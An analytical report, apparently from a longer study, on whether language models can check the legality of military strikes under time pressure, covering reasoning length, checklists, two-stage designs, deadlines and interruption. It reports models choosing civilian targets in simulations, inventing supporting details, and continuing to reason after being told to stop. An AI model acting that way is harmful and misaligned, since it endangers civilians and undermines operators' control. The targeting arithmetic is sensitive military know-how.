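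The speed test covered only the three small models, which ran on a gaming laptop. They took between 17 and 31 seconds per scenario, against a limit of five seconds. To make the models faster, the researchers stored each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16. This cut Llama-3.2-3B's time from 26.8 to 17.1 seconds, but its compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. The compressed models still met the limit in fewer than 15% of scenarios.

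The time result is less damaging than it looks, because the models were writing whole plans and a verdict takes far fewer tokens. In *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models*, Zheng and Chen (2026) used Qwen3.5-4B, the slowest of the three models on the laptop, to choose between supplied answers. They added a tiny trained component that turns the model's internal state into a probability for each answer. This took 0.08 seconds on a data-centre chip, though the inputs were much shorter. Small models can therefore be made fast enough, but their poor grasp of the law is a reason not to use them.

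The compression result is more worrying for units that want to run a model locally. The 27-billion-parameter laptop model in the earlier example also used 4 bits per parameter. WARBENCH compressed only models of about three or four billion parameters, so a larger one might lose less. An army would still need to test the compressed version it intended to use.

WARBENCH has other limits as evidence about legality checks. It scores plans that the models wrote themselves, whereas a legal adviser reviews somebody else's proposal. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) has the same limit. In its 90 simulated crises, three older models all chose civilian targets at times, but none had to review an order. A model that writes a bad plan might still spot the fault in someone else's. The WARBENCH tests also date from January and February 2026, and the models' developers have since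 released stronger ones. The compliance scores are best read as evidence of how much models differ, not as an estimate of what current models can do.

### A checklist in place of extra time

One small experiment within WARBENCH comes closer to legal review. To test whether the judges were trustworthy, the researchers asked five models whether a given plan broke the law in each of 27 scenarios. The models agreed with human experts in 88.9% of cases on average when they had the experts' checklist, and in 71.1% when they didn't.

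The published percentages fit only a sample of 13 lawful and 14 unlawful plans, so the two error rates can be calculated separately. Without a checklist, the average model passed about 37% of the unlawful plans and wrongly rejected 20% of the lawful ones. The checklist cut these rates to about 16% and 6%.

The effect in practice would depend on how many proposed strikes are unlawful. If staff proposed 1,000 strikes and 20 were unlawful, a model with the checklist would, at those rates, clear about three of the 20 and raise about 60 false alarms. Without the checklist, it would clear seven and raise almost 200 false alarms. In both cases most of its objections would be wrong, and commanders might start to ignore them. The rates are rough, since one different answer in a sample of 27 would change a model's score by almost four percentage points.

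Reading a checklist takes almost no time. Writing a 20-token answer to each of 15 items would take about five seconds at 62 tokens a second, which is still far less than the wait at the higher reasoning settings.

Jayarao and colleagues also found cases where a checklist worked better than reasoning. On safety comparisons, such as whether an answer properly refused a harmful request, their four-billion-parameter model scored 95.3% with a checklist, 87.7% with reasoning and 84.2% with neither. The checklist needed less computation than reasoning. On reasoning problems, the checklist raised the score only from 77.1% to 78.5%, while reasoning raised it to 96.1%. The 0.6-billion-parameter model did worse on safety with a checklist than without one.

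A checklist therefore seems to help most when the task is to apply known criteria and the model is capable enough to follow them. Much of a legality review consists of such tasks, like checking whether the target is on a list, whether someone has identified it, and whether the damage estimate is for this weapon and this location. A question such as "Is the expected harm excessive?" still leaves the hardest judgment to be made. The WARBENCH experts made even proportionality more specific by drawing on earlier cases. People needed three to five hours to verify and annotate each scenario, which is longer than anyone has once a dynamic target appears.

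### Lending Jev another model's reasoning

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, tested a way to combine Jev's speed with some of the benefit of reasoning. They gave seven language models multiple-choice questions from five exam-style benchmarks and cut each model off after a fixed number of tokens. Jev then received the question, the options and roughly the last 1,000 tokens of the unfinished reasoning, and picked an answer. If a model finished before the cut-off, the researchers kept its own answer.

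Jev answered 68.0% of the questions correctly with no reasoning to read. With a cut-off at 1,500 tokens, the combination scored 75.8%, close to the 76.9% that the language models averaged when they reasoned to the end. The models scored 71.7% when they had to give their own answers at the cut-off. The researchers estimate that the combination would take 16.5 seconds per question, against 72.6 for full reasoning, but they based this on recorded runs and did not interrupt the models live.

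The benefit varied between exams. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, Jev scored 88.6% alone and 95.0% with the borrowed reasoning. On the much harder MedXpertQA, it scored 32.2% alone and 49.9% with it. In a separate analysis, reading the end of the finished reasoning changed 14% of Jev's answers from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong.

The simpler method of having GPT-6 Luna reason briefly by itself may do as well as the 1,500-token combinations. In the researchers' 28 comparisons, Luna was cheaper every time and at least as accurate in 18.

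All of these were exam questions, which supply the necessary facts and have one accepted answer. A target file may lack the decisive fact, and two competent lawyers may disagree about proportionality. The study gives good reason to think half-finished reasoning is worth using when time runs out, but its percentages do not apply to strikes.

### A fast check first, then a slower one

In a two-stage design, a fast check settles the plain cases and passes the rest to a slower model or to the legal adviser. If the fast check takes *f* seconds, the slow one takes *s* seconds and a share *p* of cases goes on to the slow one, the average time is

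f + p × s

Suppose the fast check takes one second and is wrong in 150 of 1,000 cases, while the slow check takes 60 seconds and is wrong in 50. The fast check sends the 300 cases in which its confidence is lowest to the slow check, so the average time per case is 1 + 0.3 × 60 = 19 seconds.

If low confidence is a good sign of error, most of the fast check's mistakes will be among those 300 cases. Say that 130 of its 150 mistakes are, which leaves 20 in the cases it settles. The cases it passes to the slow check are harder than average, so suppose the slow check gets 30 of them wrong. The two checks together then make 50 errors, the same as the slow check alone, in about a third of the time.

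If confidence is unrelated to error, the 300 cases are a random sample. The fast check's results then still contain 105 of its 150 mistakes, and the slow check adds 15 more.

| Design | Errors per 1,000 cases | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 150 | 1 s |
| Two stages, confidence unrelated to error | 120 | 19 s |
| Two stages, low confidence where errors are | 50 | 19 s |
| Slow check alone | 50 | 60 s |

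Li, Miao and colleagues tested such a design with Jev as the fast stage and GPT-6 Astra as the slow one. Jev passed 31% of 1,610 comparisons to GPT-6 Astra, and the pair was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone. In a live run on part of the set, the median answer took 0.27 seconds instead of 2.10. Jev's confidence was a good guide in this test. Answers to which it gave a probability of at least 90% were wrong in 2.1% of ordinary comparisons and 6.5% of difficult ones.

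Jev's confidence was a poor guide on other material. When asked whether free-form answers contained false claims, with no reference text to check them against, Jev was right 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. A slower second stage would not have solved the problem, because GPT-5.4 scored only 56.0% and was even more confident. A legality question with good evidence in the file resembles the tasks on which Jev did well, but one that depends on an unsupported claim in the file looks more like this task, on which every model failed.

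Hard cases also reduce the time saved. When Wang and colleagues let Jev settle only the questions on which its confidence was high, it settled between 79% and 93% of questions in two easier exams but about 21% in MedXpertQA. If 79% of cases went on to the slow stage, as in MedXpertQA, the average time in the example would be 48 seconds. Even when the average is low, a commander whose case goes to the slow stage waits 61 seconds for an answer, which may miss the deadline.

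Zheng and Chen built both stages into one small model, with a gate that predicts whether reasoning would improve the answer. Across 768 questions on logic, reading and science, answering at once gave 71% accuracy in 0.08 seconds. Reasoning for up to 1,024 tokens gave 86% in 9.4 seconds. Reasoning only where it seemed useful, and stopping once the answer looked settled, gave 84% in 5.1 seconds.

A second stage protects less well against errors that both models share. Jev and GPT-6 Astra were both right or both wrong in all but two of the 2,332 cases where Jev's confidence was at its maximum. For example, a slower model given the same outdated record of the school in Minab would probably have given the same answer as the fast one.

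In the fast stage, a match with the no-strike list is enough to stop a strike while somebody looks into it. The lack of a match shows only that nobody has listed the place, so fixed rules cannot clear a strike. For a model, it makes sense to require more confidence to clear a strike than to stop one, although this sends more cases to the slow stage.

Those levels are best set by testing on the actual work, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also advises, because a threshold that suits one task may not suit another. In the experiments by Li, Miao and colleagues, about 100 labelled cases and a cautious way of choosing the threshold were enough to cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%. For strikes, military lawyers would have to label the cases, which would need to include enough unlawful proposals to show how often the fast check confidently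 clears one.

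## Does longer reasoning give a better legal answer?

Some written reasoning usually gives a better legal answer than none, but the benefit of adding more shrinks quickly. When the target file lacks the deciding fact, longer reasoning can make a model more likely to guess.

### Why written reasoning can help

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it writes out some reasoning before the verdict, each new token can build on the earlier ones, so the model can work through the problem in stages instead of getting from the file to the verdict in a single step.

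If the order is "Engage the parachutist", the evidence of who the parachutist is might be a radio report, 15 pages into the file, that an aircraft was hit two minutes earlier. A model that answers immediately has to connect that report with the rule on parachutists and its exception for airborne troops in one step. A model that first writes down the rule and the exception can then use them to look for evidence of who the parachutist is.

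Longer reasoning should help most when a case takes several steps to work through, and least when the model doesn't know the rule, as seemed to happen with the small models in WARBENCH.

### Tests on legal tasks

One large gain comes from a study of US trade secret law. A lawyer facing an unfavourable precedent looks for a difference between the two cases that is important enough to justify another outcome. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, split this work into three tasks of increasing difficulty:

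1. List the differences that could weaken the comparison.
2. Take one difference and decide whether one side could stress it, and whether the other could play it down by pointing to other facts.
3. List every difference that one side could stress and the other could not play down.

A program generated 253 pairs of cases for each task, with four relevant facts in each case, and used fixed rules to compute the correct answers.

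Every model listed the differences perfectly. On assessing a single difference, the version of Qwen3-235B that answers directly was right 30.0% of the time, and the version trained to reason was right 78.7% of the time. On the combined task, the direct version got nothing right, while the reasoning version was right 34.0% of the time, the best result of any model. Some of the gap may come from other differences in how Alibaba trained the two versions.

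*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect. The models read a legal question in Chinese and had to choose the better of two answers. The 1,331 questions ranged from reciting statutes to predicting sentences and drafting indictments, and human annotators confirmed which answer was better.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning on, with a reference answer |
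|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.2% | 86.9% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.3% | 83.0% | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.0% | 77.8% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.6% | 75.7% | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.1% | 74.9% | – |

Reasoning helped four of the five models and hurt one. For Claude Opus 4.7, the gain was about nine questions out of 1,331, which could easily be chance. Having a correct reference answer to compare against helped far more than reasoning did. Nobody has a reference answer for a target that has just appeared, although the experts' checklist in WARBENCH served a similar purpose.

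The two studies' results probably differ because the models had different amounts of work to do. Most of the answers in Huang and colleagues' test already contained a written analysis, so the model only had to pick the better one. In the trade secret study, it had to trace every link itself. A legality check that works from a raw target file is closer to the trade secret study. One that reviews a justification already drafted by staff is closer to Huang and colleagues' test and may gain little from reasoning.

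### Why wrong answers tend to be longer

Zhang and colleagues also found that models wrote more when they were wrong. When GPT-5 assessed a single difference, it averaged 4,456 reasoning tokens for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. The researchers suggest that models may fall into unproductive loops on difficult problems.

That may happen, but the figures do not show that the extra tokens caused the errors. A hard case can cause both long reasoning and a wrong answer. Suppose a model faces 80 easy cases and 20 hard ones. It spends 3,000 tokens on each easy case and gets four wrong, then spends 6,000 on each hard case and gets eight wrong. Its wrong answers average 5,000 tokens and its right ones about 3,400, a relative gap similar to GPT-5's, even if length made no difference in any single case.

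GPT-5's average for wrong answers also comes from only about 20 cases. In one case from the study's combined task, the longer reasoning was better. gpt-oss-120b reasoned briefly, missed a link between two legal concepts and got the answer wrong. Qwen3 wrote much more, often repeating itself, but applied the rules more accurately.

To find out whether length itself matters, researchers have to change it and compare answers to the same questions.

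### Making models think for longer

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested longer reasoning on three sets of maths problems, using three small open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all derived from DeepSeek-R1. Whenever a model was about to stop reasoning, the researchers blocked it and added "Wait" to make it continue. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average length grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% by 15,980 tokens. At the 62 tokens a second measured for GPT-6 Astra, the best length, 1,100 tokens, would take 18 seconds, and 15,980 tokens would take more than four minutes.

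The method is rather artificial, because a model that has finished and then reads "Wait" may treat the word as a hint that its answer was wrong.

*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique on two larger models, each with 32 billion parameters, and found a much smaller fall in accuracy. On competition maths, the better model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. On a separate set of problems graded by difficulty, longer reasoning stopped helping after 1,000 to 1,500 tokens on the easiest problems and after about 7,500 on the hardest. The details need caution because the paper's counts of answers that changed between right and wrong cannot be reconciled with its accuracy figures.

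Longer reasoning can make a model less accurate on even a trivial question when the prompt contains irrelevant material. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, told models that they had, for example, an apple and an orange, added unrelated probabilities or computer code, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. With longer reasoning, its accuracy dropped to between 85% and 90% when the distraction was mathematical, and to about 80% when it was code. In the recorded reasoning, models tried to use everything in the prompt.

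The damage varied a lot between models. When the researchers raised the reasoning setting on OpenAI's o3, its accuracy stayed about the same on questions with mathematical distractions and improved on those with code. DeepSeek R1 did badly when it chose how long to reason. Gema and colleagues ranked its five answers to each question by length, and with five distractions in the prompt, accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest to 30% for the longest. Because they compared answers to the same question, differences in question difficulty can't explain the drop, though an answer might still run long because that attempt was going badly. Longer reasoning caused no similar drop on ordinary arithmetic tests.

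A target file seems more like the fruit question than an arithmetic test, because it may contain old sightings, reports about neighbouring buildings and the history of the unit, with only two or three lines that matter for the verdict. That is a good reason to give the model a short file and a list of questions to answer.

Models can also reach the right answer and then change it to a wrong one as they keep reasoning. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) call this harmful overthinking in *Thinking Past the Answer*. They cut off the reasoning after each step and made the model answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3's final answer was right 55.8% of the time. For another 22.1% of the questions, its final answer was wrong, but it would have answered correctly if stopped earlier.

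The second figure overstates what better stopping could achieve. Finding the first correct point requires the answer key, and a model that switches between four options will sometimes land on the right one by luck. Caldarella and colleagues reply that, in their image tests, models lost correct answers more often on open questions (24%), where luck should matter less, than on multiple-choice ones (11%). That is a fair reply, but nobody has a reliable way to stop a model before it loses a correct answer. When the researchers stopped the image models as soon as their answer had stayed the same for five steps, the reasoning was about half as long, but the rate of lost answers rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. Even badly timed reasoning was much better than none, since Qwen3 got only 37.0% of the GPQA questions right without reasoning.

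The effect persists in recent work. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (November 2026), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues tested five reasoning models on maths, science, code and factual questions. They interrupted the reasoning at random points and generated eight answers at each. Correctness sometimes fell at later points by more than random variation could explain. Some correct answers from stopping early had weaker reasoning behind them. This matters for a legality check because a commander may need to see why a strike is lawful as well as whether it is.

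No published experiment appears to have varied the reasoning length of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The strongest models tested this way are more than a year old, and the effect of longer reasoning differed widely among them, so an army would have to measure it on the model it meant to use.

Extra computation can be more useful when a model uses it for several separate attempts. Ghosal and colleagues divided about 16,000 tokens among independent lines of reasoning and took the most common answer. This was up to 22% more accurate than one long line of reasoning. It could also be much quicker, since 16 attempts of 1,000 tokens take no longer than one of them if enough computers are free. For a legality check, disagreement between the attempts would also be informative. But if all the attempts use the same incomplete file, a majority vote cannot supply the missing information.

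### When the deciding fact is missing

The file on a dynamic target is usually incomplete, so how a model handles missing facts matters more than how well it solves maths problems.

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 models on factual questions without letting them look anything up. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say they didn't know. Longer reasoning consistently improved accuracy in few of the models, and it often produced more wrong answers. As GPT-5 mini's reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens on one test, the share of questions it got wrong rose by more than 15 percentage points. For gpt-oss-20b, the rise was 25 points.

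The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is

share attempted × share of attempts that are wrong

Longer reasoning mainly increased the share of questions attempted. On the same test, 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new errors were on questions it had declined to answer when it reasoned less. In one example, the model first guessed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and ended "fairly sure" of the date, which was wrong. The team watching the white Corolla in Kabul made a similar mistake over eight hours, but by misreading real events rather than inventing evidence.

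Some models showed the opposite pattern. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors when it reasoned for longer, mostly because it declined more questions. Whether longer reasoning makes a model more or less likely to answer seems to depend on the model, perhaps on how its developer trained it.

Zhao and colleagues also proved a limit on what reasoning alone can do. In simplified form it is

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M)

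*A* is the true answer, *R* is the model's response and *M* is everything the model has to go on. *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. So a response cannot reveal more about the truth than the model's knowledge and input contain. In the proof, *M* is only the trained model, because the questions came with no evidence, but the same logic holds if *M* includes a target file. Reasoning can combine clues scattered through the file, but it cannot distinguish a weapons store from a house if nothing in the file or the model's training does.

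As GPT-5 mini reasoned longer with a search tool, its accuracy on hard-to-find facts rose from 41.2% to 53.0%, and its share of wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than ten percentage points. Extra time therefore helps a legality check more if it can query databases and old drone footage than if it can only reread the file.

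*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) tested whether reasoning makes models worse at recognising that a question has no determinate answer. Seven models each answered 45 questions five times under each of five instructions, giving 7,875 responses. The correct answer to 31 of the questions was "cannot be determined", which the prompt listed as an option.

| Instruction to the model | Correctly chose "cannot be determined" |
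|---|---|
| Answer directly | 77.1% |
| Think in up to three short steps | 66.5% |
| Think in about seven steps | 64.7% |
| Think in about 15 steps | 64.4% |
| Think with no limit on length | 62.1% |

Accuracy hardly changed on the other 14 questions, which had definite answers, so the instruction to reason did not make the models worse at everything. The total fall was 15 points, of which more than ten came with the first three short steps. Going from three steps to 15 added only about two points to the fall. This suggests that much of the harm comes from prompting the model to build a case at all, so a strict limit on length would prevent only part of it.

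The effect differed widely between models. The fall was clear in all three Qwen2.5 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o showed signs of a fall, but the evidence for each was inconclusive. The two weakest models showed no fall, and one of them, Phi-3.5, did better when it reasoned. When Bogdan let the effect of length vary from question to question, the probability that reasoning did harm was 93.5%, just short of the 95% threshold set for the main test.

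The questions are also a problem, because 20 of the 31 were long-range forecasts, such as whether trade within Africa will pass a certain level by 2030. A model that answers "no" may be making a sensible prediction, but the scoring counts it as an error. A building in a target file, by contrast, has a definite use that somebody could find out.

Bogdan's data also show that natural length, the number of steps a model actually writes, can be misleading. Longer reasoning appeared to help models recognise unanswerable questions when the analysis used natural length, but made them worse at it when the analysis used the length that the instructions had assigned at random. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of right and wrong answers relies on natural length, so it could make longer reasoning look either more or less helpful than it is.

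### Teaching a model to stop

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, used questions closer to an incomplete target file. Some were school maths problems with one necessary fact removed. Others were unanswerable for various reasons, such as a false premise. The prompt included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to stop as soon as the model detected this.

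Reasoning models from six families still recognised these unanswerable questions less reliably than people did. Overall, they also did worse than versions of the same models without the extra reasoning training. People spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, while the models tended to write more on the unanswerable ones. Yet the models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing. Much of the rest may have been repeated attempts to solve an unsolvable problem.

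The researchers then trained four small models, with four or eight billion parameters. They rewarded correct answers and justified refusals, and reduced the reward if a model kept reasoning after establishing whether anything essential was missing. Correct refusals rose by 14.7% on average, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models kept their ability to answer complete questions.

An army could build training material for a legality check in the same way, by deleting one important fact from a complete target file. The material would also need many complete files, because a model that learned to refuse everything would be useless to a commander.

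Newer and larger models probably need this training too. In the medical test described earlier, GPT-6 Sol also tended not to report gaps. That test did not vary the length of reasoning, so it cannot show whether more reasoning would have helped.

### One strike, three versions

Suppose the truck-mounted missile launcher is again beside a row of houses, with an armed aircraft overhead. Staff might propose three quite different strikes.

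Medics are treating the launcher's wounded crew in a clinic, and somebody proposes bombing it so that the crew can't return to the fight. The law protects medical units unless the enemy uses them for harmful acts outside their humanitarian duties, and treating wounded fighters is not such an act. A model can work through this and reject the strike in about 100 tokens, which takes less than two seconds at 62 tokens a second. That brief reasoning is useful because a model that answered at once might overlook the exception or misapply it. Another minute adds nothing to the legal answer, but it gives the model more chances to produce guesses that the file doesn't support, such as that the crew might be commanding other launchers from their beds.

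The launcher is about to fire at a military base. Operators have watched the houses all morning and know how many people are inside. Staff propose a 500-pound bomb, which has a 90% chance of destroying the launcher and is expected to kill four civilians. The aircraft also carries two small missiles. Each has an 80% chance of destroying the launcher and is expected to kill one civilian.

A quick check might compare the bomb with a single small missile and accept the bomb as more reliable. A model with more time could notice that the crew can fire the second missile if the first one misses. The chance of success is then

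0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96

and the expected number of civilian deaths is 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2. The two missiles are better than the bomb on both counts, provided the launcher can't fire or drive away between shots. Because the law requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapon, this extra reasoning could change the legal answer as well as save lives.

The model still has to judge whether 1.2 expected deaths are excessive relative to the advantage of stopping the launch. Once it has stated both sides correctly, more text will mostly repeat the comparison. Several separate attempts would be a better use of the time. If the model found the strike lawful in seven out of ten attempts but not in the other three, the commander would know that the case was close and that the legal adviser should look at it.

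**The building of unknown use.** A van has driven from the launcher to a house at the end of the row, and two men have carried in long boxes. Staff propose bombing the house as a missile store. The file has no information on who lives there or what was in the boxes.

Reasoning can identify the gap and suggest how to fill it. It can also search the file for an overlooked clue, such as an earlier report of a delivery to the same address. If the file contains no such clue, the model has reached the limit that Zhao and colleagues describe. Suppose the evidence so far supports a 30% chance that the house is a missile store. A model that keeps writing may raise that estimate without any new evidence. It may treat the van as a reason to suspect the boxes, then treat the boxes as evidence that the house is a missile store.

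One look from a drone could change the estimate a great deal. Suppose the drone sees washing on the roof and children's bicycles by the door, and that this is five times as likely at an ordinary home as at a missile store. The odds that the building is a missile store then fall from 3:7 (30%) to 3:35 (about 8%).

The model is most useful when it answers briefly that the file does not establish what the house is used for and that the drone should look at the roof and the entrance. Until then, the Protocol's presumption applies and the attacker must treat the house as civilian.

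## What should happen when the deadline comes before the answer?

Before anyone uses a machine legality check, a commander has to choose the default action, either holding the strike or proceeding, for when the check doesn't return a result in time. Holding is the better default when the target will still be there in ten minutes, but it is much harder to defend when the target is about to kill someone. The default also applies when the model refuses to answer or returns something unusable.

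The default action when a review misses its deadline determines which answers can change the outcome. If the default is to hold the strike, the review makes a difference only by clearing lawful strikes in time, because an unlawful strike would have been held anyway. If the default is to proceed, the review matters only when it finds a strike unlawful before the deadline.

### What two averages can hide

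Suppose staff propose 1,000 strikes, of which 20 are unlawful. When the check finishes, it catches 90% of the unlawful strikes and, to keep things simple, never objects to a lawful one. It finishes on time in 80% of cases. Someone who had measured accuracy and speed separately would multiply them and expect the check to stop

20 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 14.4

unlawful strikes. That is right only if the check is as quick on unlawful strikes as on lawful ones. Suppose it answers on time for only 40% of the unlawful ones, because they take more working out. It then finishes eight of the 20 and catches 7.2 of them. If late means proceed, the army stops half as many unlawful strikes as it expected.

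If the rule is to hold a strike when the answer is late, the other 12 unlawful strikes wait too, and the total stopped rises to 19.2. But 200 answers are late in all, so 188 lawful strikes also wait.

In this example, 6% of the strikes with late answers are unlawful, compared with 1% of the rest. A late answer is therefore a weak sign that a strike is unlawful, and proceeding by default ignores that sign.

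Accuracy measured only on finished answers can mislead in a similar way. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, point out that at any limit an answer may be correct, wrong or incomplete, and that the set of completed answers changes with the limit. They asked one small model several times for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One attempt gave the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another gave a wrong answer after 3,032, and a third was still testing primes when it hit the cap of 4,096. If a model gets 48 of 50 easy cases and 30 of 50 hard ones right, a deadline that cuts off all the hard cases raises its accuracy on finished answers from 78% to 96%, while the number of right answers falls from 78 to 48.

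### Late answers in a simulated laboratory

*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) measured how large this kind of error can be in an automated laboratory, where a process keeps running while the model computes. The model received noisy measurements of a simulated sample, either optical fibre or quantum dots (tiny semiconductor particles), and had to accept or reject it. Accepting a good sample earned one point, accepting a bad one lost a point, and rejecting scored roughly zero. Because the researchers had written the simulation, they could calculate the exact value of each choice. If the answer was late, the system rejected the sample.

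Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, was tested in a fast mode and in a thinking mode that let it reason first. Without a deadline, thinking cut the average loss, compared with the best possible decision, from 0.268 points to 0.057. In a separate test on new samples with a 2.1-second deadline, almost all of thinking's advantage over fast mode disappeared.

To find out why, the researchers collected answers to 1,200 new decisions, recorded when each answer arrived, and then applied deadlines to the recordings. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, 45% of the thinking answers were on time. On average, each of these gained 0.051 points over rejecting the sample, while each late answer would have gained 0.251, about five times as much.

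The size of the resulting overestimate follows from a short calculation. Let *t* be the share of answers that arrive on time, *O* the average worth of an on-time answer and *L* that of a late one. Multiplying the on-time share by the average worth of all answers gives *t*(*tO* + (1 − *t*)*L*). The system actually receives *tO*. When every answer is valid, as it was here, the difference is

overestimate = t × (1 − t) × (L − O)

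For the 1,200 decisions, this is 0.4525 × 0.5475 × 0.2002, or about 0.050. The separate averages predicted that thinking would produce a gain of 0.073 per decision, but the actual gain was 0.023. Part of that gap came from mixing different kinds of decision. Predicting within groups of similar decisions lowered the figure to 0.047, still about twice the actual gain.

The formula gives the same result for the 1,000 strikes. If a strike goes ahead whenever the answer is late, an answer has value only when it stops an unlawful strike. On-time answers stop 7.2 unlawful strikes out of 800, and late answers would have stopped 10.8 out of 200 had they arrived in time. The overestimate is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.054 − 0.009) = 0.0072 per strike, or 7.2 strikes in 1,000.

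In thinking mode, the model could choose how much to reason, and 96% of the answers that met the 2.1-second deadline used no reasoning tokens. Answers with more than 400 reasoning tokens were worth 0.526 on average, but all of them were late. This doesn't prove that the reasoning made them valuable, since the model may have reasoned longest about samples where a good answer could add the most value.

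When Barazandeh and colleagues repeated the test on 300 new decisions, separate averages again overstated thinking's advantage over fast mode, by 0.019 points compared with 0.024 the first time. Fast mode delivered more in the first run, but thinking came out slightly ahead in the second, by a margin that could be chance. The researchers detected no clear effect of the deadline on the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose direct answers were already good.

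They also rescored the same answers as if a late one meant accepting the sample, the experiment's equivalent of proceeding. Late answers then counted far more heavily against the result. At 2.1 seconds in the first run, thinking's shortfall against fast mode grew from 0.025 to 0.222. At four and six seconds, the error from using separate averages also changed direction and understated thinking's advantage. An army therefore can't correct for lateness with a fixed discount, and has to test the check with the default it means to use when an answer is late.

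The best model also depended on the deadline. In another comparison, which included many difficult decisions, answers from Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, were worth an average of 0.454 if the laboratory waited for all of them. With a 2.1-second deadline, the average value was 0.047 for Opus and 0.284 for Sonnet answering directly. Opus took a median of 2.8 seconds on easy decisions and 7.8 seconds on hard ones.

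Applying these findings to targeting is an inference, because nobody has published a similar test on strikes. The laboratory decisions had exact answers, which proportionality judgments do not, and all the hosted models came from one company. An unlawful strike that reaches a legality check probably looks lawful at first sight. Detecting the problem would require comparing an old record with a newer image or noticing a missing fact, so there is good reason to expect these cases to be slow. Blatantly unlawful orders, such as one to kill prisoners, would be the quickest to judge, but staff seldom propose them.

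### When many units ask at once

A check that meets its deadline in a test with few requests may miss it when many arrive at once. Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on one graphics processor and sent it bursts of simultaneous requests. The share of answers produced in thinking mode that arrived within 45 seconds fell from 79.2% with eight requests in a burst to 1.4% with 56.

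Under the heavier load, the server's total output tripled from 140 to 438 tokens a second, but each answer slowed from about 36 tokens a second to 17 because it had to share the processor. The average wait rose from 39 seconds to 87, a delay that an engineer watching only total output would have missed. Fast answers, which were only seven tokens long, all arrived in time, after an average of 14 seconds under the heavier load.

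A military data centre would have far more than one processor, and the 1,000 targets that US forces reportedly struck on the first day of the war in Iran average only one every 86 seconds. However, requests bunch together when an offensive opens or the enemy fires a salvo, which is also when staff are most rushed. If strikes can proceed whenever the review is late, they will go ahead without it when people are most likely to make mistakes. Holding them until the review finishes would stall attacks when the commander most wants them.

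The time limit also has to cover the work done before a request reaches the model. In one laboratory test, the researchers started the clock when a measurement became available rather than when they sent the request. Preparing and spacing out the requests took a median of 4.6 seconds, so at least 96% of answers in both modes missed the 2.1-second deadline, however quickly the model worked. For a strike, the equivalent is the time staff spend assembling the file.

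### Cutting a model off, or telling it to hurry

When time is running out, an obvious option is to interrupt the model and take whatever it has. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, using open models on maths and programming problems. They let each model finish a problem once, then cut its reasoning off at points between 10% and 90% of the full length.

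Models generally gave better answers when they were cut off later, but they did not always stop reasoning when told to. On hard problems, models interrupted early often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could grow to ten times its normal length. In programming tasks, they reasoned in code comments. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. Making a model go straight to the final answer on maths problems made its replies shorter but less accurate. A legality check would therefore need a strict limit on the whole response, including the answer.

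Asking the model to speed up did little harm on easy tasks, but on competition maths and programming, some models stopped reasoning almost as soon as they read the request and returned a wrong answer. The researchers call this panic, and accuracy fell by as much as 30%. Instructing a model to reason in terse notes from the start didn't prevent it. In one test on competition maths, Qwen3-8B panicked in 13.1% of cases with terse notes and 3.8% without them.

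New information that arrived during the reasoning reduced accuracy the most, by up to 60% when it came late. Often the model treated the correction as possibly fake and went on solving the original problem. In a strike, the correction might be that a child has just walked into the courtyard. Adding a sentence saying the user had verified the update fixed this on easier maths problems but only partly on harder tasks. That sentence could also make a model more likely to accept a false report. Restarting the check with the new fact at the top of the file is safer if there is time, though it usually takes longer than letting the model continue.

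The researchers could run this test only on open models, because commercial services generally don't let a customer interrupt the reasoning of the leading closed models and add to it. An army that uses a closed model through an ordinary connection may get nothing at the deadline.

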